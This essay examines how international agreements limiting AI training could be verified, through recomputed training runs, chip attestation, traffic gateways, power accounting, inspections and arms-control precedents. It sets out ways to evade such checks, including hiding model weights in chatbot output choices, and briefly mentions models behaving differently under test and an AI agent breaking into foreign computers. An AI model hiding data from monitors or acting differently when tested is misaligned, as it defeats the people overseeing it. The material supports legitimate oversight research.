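Suppose B's transcript has 1,000 segments and 50 of them are false. A verifier that repeats 60 segments chosen at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. But those 60 are 6 per cent of the original run, and repeating them on 1,000 H100s would take 139 days. If B saved checkpoints ten times as often, repeating 60 segments would take only 14 days, but B would have to store 10,000 checkpoints, each of which could take up terabytes.

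Sampling is also weak against a transcript with only one false segment. B could join the records of two different runs at a single point, and checking 60 of 1,000 segments would miss the join 94 per cent of the time. The verifier would therefore need tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment. It could look for sudden jumps in the weights, or test whether the model has memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on.

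B could also report one long run as several short ones. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce. But developers often continue training an existing model, so the agreement would have to add such runs together.

A more devious method is to write code that only pretends to train and instead copies in finished weights hidden in the "training data". Baker and colleagues list many tests against such tricks but acknowledge that these are rules of thumb, which researchers have tried only in limited experiments. One of the best defences is to put the training data in a random order that B can't choose. This defence doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning.

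### A secure room for secret models

B won't give A its transcript, so the repetition has to happen on a *trusted cluster*, a set of computers that both sides trust. In Baker and colleagues' design, A supplies and operates the machines, while B controls the room, blocking cables and radio signals and searching everyone who leaves. The cluster receives the full transcript but outputs only a short answer, such as whether a segment matched. Information barriers for warheads work on the same principle.

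The hardest question is which chips to use. A may need the same type as B to reproduce B's numbers, but if B's own industry designed that type, the chips could contain a hidden circuit that falsifies the result. A could instead imitate B's chips on its own hardware, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this would take about 10,000 times as much computing. At that rate, a segment that 1,000 H100s could repeat in under six hours would take them more than six years.

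*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", but there has been more progress on making results repeatable. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek released software in 2026 that makes a large commercial model give exactly the same output each time, apparently with little loss of speed. With such software, a verifier could demand an exact match when checking the answers a model gives to customers, which would leave B less room to hide a false result within the tolerance.

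### Signed reports from the chips

Attestation would let the chips provide much of this evidence. It depends on *secure boot*, which stops a chip from running unapproved system software. The approved software would record each job and sign the record with a secret key inside the chip. A certificate could then state, for example, that a certain model came from certain code and data. So that B can't delete certificates unnoticed, the chip could keep a count of them that B can't alter. If the count was 412 and B produced 411 certificates, one would be missing.

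Some chips also offer *Confidential Computing*, in which two parties supply encrypted data to a chip that runs only a program they have both approved and signs the result. A could use this to test B's model without seeing the weights. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted such confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software.

A pilot between willing partners is weak evidence of how the chips would withstand a government that owns them and wants to cheat. The security record is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security component, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. Baker and colleagues therefore expect current chips to be hackable. Manufacturers can correct some flaws with new software, but removing the others would mean replacing the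 chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has about five times that many frontier AI chips.

### Recording the traffic

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because their designers can concentrate on security instead of speed. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world:

1. The gateway overwrites parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, such as connection numbers, with random values. Both states contribute to the random values, so neither can choose them.
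2. It holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that B can't send a code through their timing.
3. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to A. An optical splitter gives B a copy of everything A receives.
4. Later, A picks hashes at random, and B has to produce the original data in a secure facility and show that its declared work generated them.

If 0.1 per cent of B's records were false, 3,200 such challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. Neither state has to trust the other's processors, because each can check the other's output through the splitters.

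The main weakness is that B could hide a secret model in the answers its chatbot gives customers. A model often has several equally good choices for the next word, and B could use those choices as a code. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, even after checks, a data centre with 200,000 busy chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making outputs exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

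The gateway should be cheap, as the team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small group of engineers. So far the team has a design and a software simulation, which handled 39 megabits a second, about 1/2,500 of the speed of one typical data-centre link. Specialised hardware already does similar work at full speed, but nobody has yet validated the whole system.

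The gateway also can't stop B from training a forbidden model and using it inside the building. To detect that, A would need network taps between the servers. A single tap could fill a terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the taps would have to record random samples. Tapping the links between individual chips would require redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the machine.

A simpler option is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, so that they can still answer text questions but can't train a large model together efficiently. In the example, B could have accepted such a limit for the week it says it was serving customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this especially promising, though better methods of training across slow connections would make the limit less effective.

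### Accounting for chip-hours

Power meters could show how long the chips were busy. The verifier then works out how much of that time the declared run explains:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{maximum operations per hour} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. An H100 can in theory do about 3.6×10¹⁸ operations an hour. At 40 per cent utilisation, B's run would take about 56 million chip-hours, which matches 23 days on 100,000 chips. But if B's engineers had secretly reached 50 per cent, the run would have taken only 44 million. The other 11 million would be enough for another 2×10²⁵ operations, which would bring B exactly to the limit.

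Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can vary from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, so this method can't reliably catch small violations. A verifier could narrow the uncertainty by comparing detailed power readings with the pattern the declared work should produce, though B might learn to fake the pattern. Precise readings could require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of sensors worldwide. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

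### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. B would first commit to its weights and training data by publishing hashes. Software would then turn the training run into a long list of equations that all hold only if every step was correct. B would answer random mathematical challenges about these equations, masking its answers to hide the underlying numbers. A false claim would have a negligible chance of passing.

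Such a proof could replace the trusted cluster for checking that B did the training it declared, but the extra computing it requires is an obstacle. In 2023 Shavit rejected cryptographic methods for large training runs because they were too inefficient to scale. If a proof took 1,000 times as much computing as the work itself (an invented figure), B's data centre would need 63 years to prove its 23-day run. Proving only 60 of the run's 10,000 segments would take 139 days.

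Even a proof with no overhead would show only that the declared run took place, not that the chips did nothing else, so A would still have to count the chips and account for their time.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification, drawing on both these methods and evidence from people. They intend each layer, if fully developed, to be able to verify an agreement on its own.

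| Layer | What it could detect | Access it needs | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Jobs that B hid or described falsely | Approved software on B's chips, and inspections for tampering | Some features exist, but are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Devices on B's cables, and a way to decrypt the data | Designs only; the strongest versions need new hardware |
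| Power meters and other sensors | Chip time that the declared work doesn't explain | Sensors in the data centre and a trusted cluster | Important technical problems unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Regular private contact with staff | Could start soon; effectiveness uncertain |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Staff, with agreed limits on questions | Could start soon; staff may lie convincingly |
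| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | No consent from B | In use, but hard for other states to check |

The verification layers are not fully independent. Network taps and power meters both need a trusted cluster to analyse secret data securely, so a failure of that cluster could disable both. The layers based on people would help protect the technical ones, because secretly altering chips or sensors takes skilled staff who might report it.

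To make reporting safer, Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees visit an office secured by the verifier. Every visit would last the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Hundreds of people work on a typical large model (OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4), though that number could fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

### Why people still have to visit

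A signed log shows that someone used a particular chip's key, but not that the chip is in the declared building, that nobody has copied the key, or that the data centre has no unlisted chips. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide, so inspectors could detect them afterwards.

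Inspectors couldn't see a flaw that a chip's designer had built in by looking at the finished chip. To find it, specialists would have to take sample chips apart layer by layer, photograph the circuits under powerful microscopes and compare them with the approved design. This destroys the samples, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers.

Inspectors would also have to establish how many chips exist. It would be easiest to count them at the factory, as American inspectors counted missiles at Votkinsk. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the size AI training needs. Inspectors could record each chip at the plant and later check whether a random sample of chips was still with the registered owners.

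### What the checks could expose

| Check | What A might learn | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting chips | The layout of the site and which racks do military work | Take sampled servers to a neutral site, without their storage drives |
| Repeating training | Model weights, training data and methods | Let only a short answer leave the trusted cluster |
| Recording traffic | Customers' questions and the model's answers | Give A only hashes, and keep the data for a short time |
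| Measuring power | When the chips are busy and perhaps what kind of work they do | Read the meters on site with B's staff present |
| Interviewing staff | Trade secrets | Agree on the questions beforehand |

Model weights are the most valuable secret, because anyone who copies them has the model. One way to measure the risk is to count the bits that leave the trusted cluster. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 1,000 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion, so A couldn't reconstruct B's model from the answers. But the count doesn't show how valuable each answer is. A single answer could reveal that B's model can find flaws in a certain weapon system, so B would also need a say in which questions A may ask.

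Human auditors would be better than a fixed program at investigating anything odd, but they need to see more than the program does. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do this work, since operators can erase what those systems have learned.

Customer data is a different problem, because the checks require B to keep records it might otherwise delete. Storing them adds only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a model, but some AI companies promise certain customers not to store their data at all. Baker and colleagues propose keeping the data for only a few days, storing only a random sample, or letting large customers hold their own records.

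Military work is the hardest to protect, because even the subject of a computation may be secret. B could ask to exempt some chips, but the more chips were exempt, the more computation it could hide. B could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days with 20,000 exempt H100s, or in about four years with 2,000. Inspectors could slow such a run further by checking that the exempt chips have no fast connections to one another.

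## Which lessons of arms control apply to an agreement on AI?

The lessons about counting objects and limiting what inspectors see apply to AI with some changes, because inspectors can count chips and visit data centres. Methods of accounting for weapons material fail for trained models, because anyone with a model's file can copy it. Arms control also offers little guidance for a contest in which one side expects a small lead to become permanent.

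### What nuclear inspectors have already dealt with

Baker makes the fullest case for learning from nuclear verification. He considers only rules on training AI with large numbers of specialised chips, and assumes that mechanisms built into the chips would help verify compliance. For each objection he expects, he asks whether states overcame a similar or worse one in nuclear arms control. He did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, a company that such rules would cover.

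The arms-control practice of declaring sites also applies to data centres, though states may not want to reveal where these are. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, which was much more dangerous. Satellites can find the largest data centres anyway.

States also let inspectors stand close to centrifuges and missiles, with covers over what they didn't need to see. Baker quotes a 1998 IAEA report that found no substantiated leak of confidential safeguards information since 1970, a much better record than the UN inspectors had in Iraq. Inspectors could count a warhead while a cover hid its design, but this lesson needs changes for AI because the secret data and weights in a training run are also the evidence. Limiting what inspectors see therefore depends on trusted clusters and other methods that engineers have yet to prove, and Baker's optimism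 is conditional on them.

Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost less than or about as much as states accept for nuclear safeguards, provided that the rules can leave out ordinary consumer chips. Salaries could raise that cost. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The 232 chip inspectors in Shavit's estimate would cost at most about $30 million a year at the inspectorates' rates, and $116 million to $696 million at the companies' rates. Checking serial numbers doesn't require a leading AI engineer, so the shortage of such engineers matters more for judging whether a training record is genuine.

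Baker's last lesson is to start with a limited system and leave room to expand it. The IAEA at first inspected only research reactors, then all declared nuclear facilities, and after the discovery of Iraq's programme it began looking for undeclared ones. The lesson applies to AI, but the nuclear timetable is too slow. The IAEA's expansion took more than thirty years, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

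It therefore matters who can change the rules. The IAEA could adopt some improvements, such as new equipment, by majority vote, but wider access needed each state's consent and took years longer to spread. After 1991 the agency also found that it already had powers it hadn't been using, including environmental sampling. An AI treaty could likewise give its technical body broad authority from the start, even if the body used only part of it at first. But states could also use flexible rules to weaken the system, which worried the negotiators of the early safeguards.

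### Models can be copied

Nuclear accountancy works because stolen material leaves a gap in the stock. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the copy. Inspectors can therefore use this method to account for chips, but not for models.

Copying also makes late detection much less useful. Inspectors who found an illegal missile could watch the host destroy it. Daley points out that if a monitoring system catches a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model, it provides information but no warning. To give a warning, the checks would have to take place during training.

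For the same reason, some compromises from past arms-control treaties would be dangerous in an AI treaty. START I let either side suspend almost the whole verification system in a crisis while it dispersed its forces to protect them. A country could not build many new missiles in a month without checks, but the owner of 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in that time.

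Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that dual use is a harder problem for AI, because sarin has no civilian use while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. This overstates the difference, since uranium enrichment plants also have both civilian and military uses. Nuclear inspectors handle this by measuring material, which is easier than judging intentions, and an AI treaty could do something similar by limiting the number of operations used to train a model.

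Limits on what a model can do would have to be verified differently. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested setting common benchmarks using several tests together with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A foreign inspector would have to run such tests on the model itself and confirm that it was the one the company really used. Unlike a missile, a model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

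Private ownership of the secrets is a smaller obstacle, because chemical companies already accept international inspectors under managed access. But a chemical company can usually keep a recipe secret and still show inspectors what they need to check, which may be harder for an AI company. AI inspectors would also need the cooperation of laboratories, cloud providers and chipmakers, which Daley notes have different secrets and incentives.

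### Monitoring first, visits later

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty. It would work with industry as the OPCW does and rely on a monitoring network as the test-ban organisation does. The network would continuously collect electricity data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit when the network detected an anomaly or a member asked, and would routinely visit the most important sites.

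Continuous monitoring is a sensible main layer of verification for an AI agreement, but it would produce many more false alarms than the test-ban network does. That network's seismographs record the effects of explosions, which are forbidden, while an electricity meter records activity that is usually legal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network watches 1,000 data centres and two are breaking the rules. Each month it flags 90 per cent of the violators and 5 per cent of the others. That makes about 52 alarms a month, of which about two are real. A visit prompted by an alarm is about 17 times as likely to find a violator as a visit to a site chosen at random, but following up every alarm would take around 620 visits a year, more than twice as many as the OPCW made to chemical plants each year before the pandemic. The inspectorate would need a way to settle most alarms without a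 visit, by asking questions or checking records.

Cameras and seals are useful only after inspectors have made a first count. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to count chips and check its instruments on site before it could rely on remote monitoring.

The proposal's most original feature is that certain anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically. No government would have to accuse another publicly, and the prospect of doing so seems to have deterred states from demanding challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Frequent false alarms might help, because an inspection would then cast less suspicion on the state inspected.

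Even if inspections are triggered automatically, the inspected state could refuse them, and a powerful ally could protect it from the consequences. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define refusal as a violation in itself. That would be better than treating refusal as proof of cheating, since innocent states also have secrets to protect.

### Should governments start with their own laboratories?

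Chennery and colleagues, working from the same Uppsala data, instead recommend starting with "bilateral government-to-lab oversight" while preparing for an international inspectorate. Their main evidence is that the parties to bilateral agreements nearly always inspect each other.

That evidence doesn't support the recommendation very well, because when a government inspects a laboratory in its own country, a rival has to trust a report from the government it suspects.

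The advice is still good as preparation. An AI treaty would need governments to collect declarations from their own companies, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Domestic inspectors could also learn which records are useful and how companies try to evade the rules before governments have to negotiate access for foreign inspectors.

Wan and colleagues likewise expect AI rules to rely on reporting and agreed triggers, because deep access to systems and training data is much harder to implement and justify. They attribute the strongest verification systems of the past to "political symmetry", meaning that both sides had equal reason and ability to demand checks. The United States and China would lack that symmetry if one had a clear lead in AI.

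The leading states could reduce the problem by accepting inspections first. When other countries feared that nuclear inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, the nuclear-weapon states volunteered to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants, which Baker says was reportedly critical in easing the concern. American and Chinese companies could similarly open some commercial data centres to international inspectors, although this would reveal nothing about military ones.

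Countries without leading AI companies could also make access to their markets conditional on independent audits and tests before release. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to do this. It could work on companies that want customers there, but it would have no effect on a secret government project that sells nothing.

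### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley argues that fear of espionage, better analysis and political demands for certainty could reinforce one another in an AI agreement. He imagines a fairly modest deal in which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance and let a joint secretariat monitor them. The deal would let both countries keep developing AI while preventing either from surprising the other with a large undeclared run.

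Even this deal could stall, because a state that fears espionage restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. The rival can use AI to learn more from the remaining data, but the same analysis may also reveal other secrets. Reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. Future systems might find still more in stored data, so the inspected state may offer even less, while opponents of the deal in the rival state cite doubts about compliance and demand more.

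The history of arms control supports each step of this argument, but the INF talks also show that governments can stop the process by settling for narrower checks. A newer feature of the AI case is that data an inspector already holds could keep becoming more valuable. Records of a data centre's activity might reveal much more in ten years than they do now, whereas a photograph of a covered warhead probably won't.

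Daley's main remedy is *filterability*. The channels that carry monitoring data should reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. This extends the information barrier from one measurement to a whole monitoring system. Engineers would have to test what someone could learn from the system's repeated answers, or from combining those answers with other data.

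How much a filter can hide depends partly on how quickly the parties need a warning. A chip that reports every day whether it is complying might also reveal when a laboratory starts and finishes its runs. Reporting every three months would hide more of this, but a 29-day run that started just after one report could end two months before the next.

Daley admits that nobody has shown filterability would work against a determined state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, far less than a working treaty would need. A filter also couldn't restrict what intelligence services learn by other means. Filterability is still a good design goal, because a state has more reason to accept a check if it can confirm what the check reveals.

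He also wants the parties to agree in advance on how to test claims that a system has gaps. Independent teams would attempt specified kinds of cheating, repeat one another's results and publish ranges of uncertainty, but keep the methods secret. Governments would also have to decide how large a hidden run the system must detect, how quickly and with what probability. This would make it harder for opponents to present each new trick as proof that verification is impossible, though people who oppose the agreement itself would probably find other objections.

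The seismologists' Group of Scientific Experts is the best precedent for such joint testing, but its work took two decades, which would be too long for AI. Daley suggests short cycles of tests that could begin with parallel national exercises or unofficial groups.

### Would the leading state want a deal?

Daley's modest deal makes sense only if neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent. A state that thinks it can win a decisive advantage loses some of that advantage by warning its rival, however well the monitoring protects its secrets. Many nuclear agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. AI may not produce a similar balance, which is probably the most serious objection to the analogy with arms control.

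The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rejects the assumption that the country leading in AI would benefit from its lead. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty argues that superintelligent AI built anywhere would threaten every country, and that states which realise this might attack others to stop them building it. A government that believed this would want a verified ban even while it was ahead.

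The answer therefore depends on what governments think superintelligence would do, which inspectors can't settle. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Donald Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation", although he also said the technology needs careful watching. (His government calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) A disaster could change minds, and *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) describes a scenario in which a joint slowdown follows a warning of that kind. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme had a similar effect on nuclear inspections. But Iraq hadn't finished a bomb when the world found out, and governments might not get a warning from AI before it does serious harm.

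### What the draft treaties propose

Researchers have been drafting AI treaties since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on training AI models with more than a set amount of compute. A later proposal, *new ai safety treaty paper out*, would allow development above a threshold under strict oversight, with mandatory audits of models and information security. No government has adopted either proposal.

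*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Verification is central to it because the parties wouldn't trust each other. Article VII covers how states use their chips, and other articles provide for a technical body, dispute resolution and amendments.

The draft would also restrict research, which is much harder to inspect. Under *Article IX*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book behind the proposal, the parties would help verify these restrictions, and reports with as many secrets removed as possible would go to an Executive Council. Arms control offers less help here because researchers don't need a large building, so most of the evidence would have to come from people and their communications.

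AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario for a deal between the United States and China in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Publishing the research would remove part of the conflict between transparency and security, because inspectors couldn't steal methods that were already public. But the leading companies and countries would have to give up much of their advantage before the deal could protect them.

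### Agreements with and without visits

At most a quarter of past arms agreements provided for on-site inspection. One way to apply that figure to AI is to design agreements that work without visits. An AI agreement could limit the size of new data centres, as SALT I limited silos, and count every large site as a training site, much as SALT II's rules treated each missile as the worst case. Such a deal might be fairly quick to negotiate, but it would also restrict hospitals and banks that need computing, and it would miss small sites and new uses of existing ones.

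The other interpretation is that rivals accepted on-site inspections when they had no other way to check compliance and could limit what the inspectors saw, as at the Votkinsk factory gate. If so, we can infer little about an AI agreement from how rare inspections were, because many of the agreements in the database didn't need them.

The second reading fits limits on training much better, since satellites can't distinguish training from other computing. The first suits simpler promises, such as a limit on construction. Some promises would need both methods. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, by a co-author of the MIRI draft, compares closing a data centre with dismantling weapons under START. Satellites could confirm that the building had gone cold, but inspectors would have to check that nobody had moved the chips elsewhere.

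### Who may look inside AI companies now?

By late 2026 several arrangements gave outsiders some access to AI developers, but none let one government inspect another's AI projects.

| Arrangement | Who gets access | Authority | What another state can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office and experts it appoints | EU law, with fines | Models that foreign companies offer in the EU |
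| Illinois audits | Independent auditors | State law | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators working inside a laboratory | The company's own pledge | Nothing |
| White House accord | An external auditor | Voluntary promise by six companies | Nothing |
| US–China AI dialogue | Nobody | Political understanding | Nothing; the two sides only exchange information |

The EU comes closest to checking across borders. Its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model from an American or Chinese company and request access to it, including the source code. It can do this because the company wants to sell in Europe, so the Office resembles the middle powers more than a treaty inspectorate. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, and those are the systems a rival would most want to inspect.

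Embedded evaluators could see more than any arms inspector has seen. Anthropic promised to admit them in September 2026, and OpenAI said it would do the same. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would give them "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The law would also let the government block unsafe models, and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

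The evaluators would be stationed where the work is done, as the American monitors were at Votkinsk, but those monitors reported to a rival government. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks for safety work. China can confirm this only through its own intelligence gathering, and the United States would be in the same position if a Chinese company announced a delay.

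In their September statements, the US and China agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). So far they have agreed only to talk. In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he also expected them to share good practice on testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

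The planned US-China incident channel resembles agreements to give notice of missile launches. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who says each government would first need to make its companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. If an AI agent broke into computers in the other country, the victims might notice and ask why no warning came. An accident that stayed inside a laboratory would be much easier to hide.

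After Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement included this commitment. It would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector who saw an officer approve a target could not tell whether the officer had thought about the decision or simply accepted the AI system's output.

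Disputes over AI chips continued at the meeting. The two leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, VOA reported.
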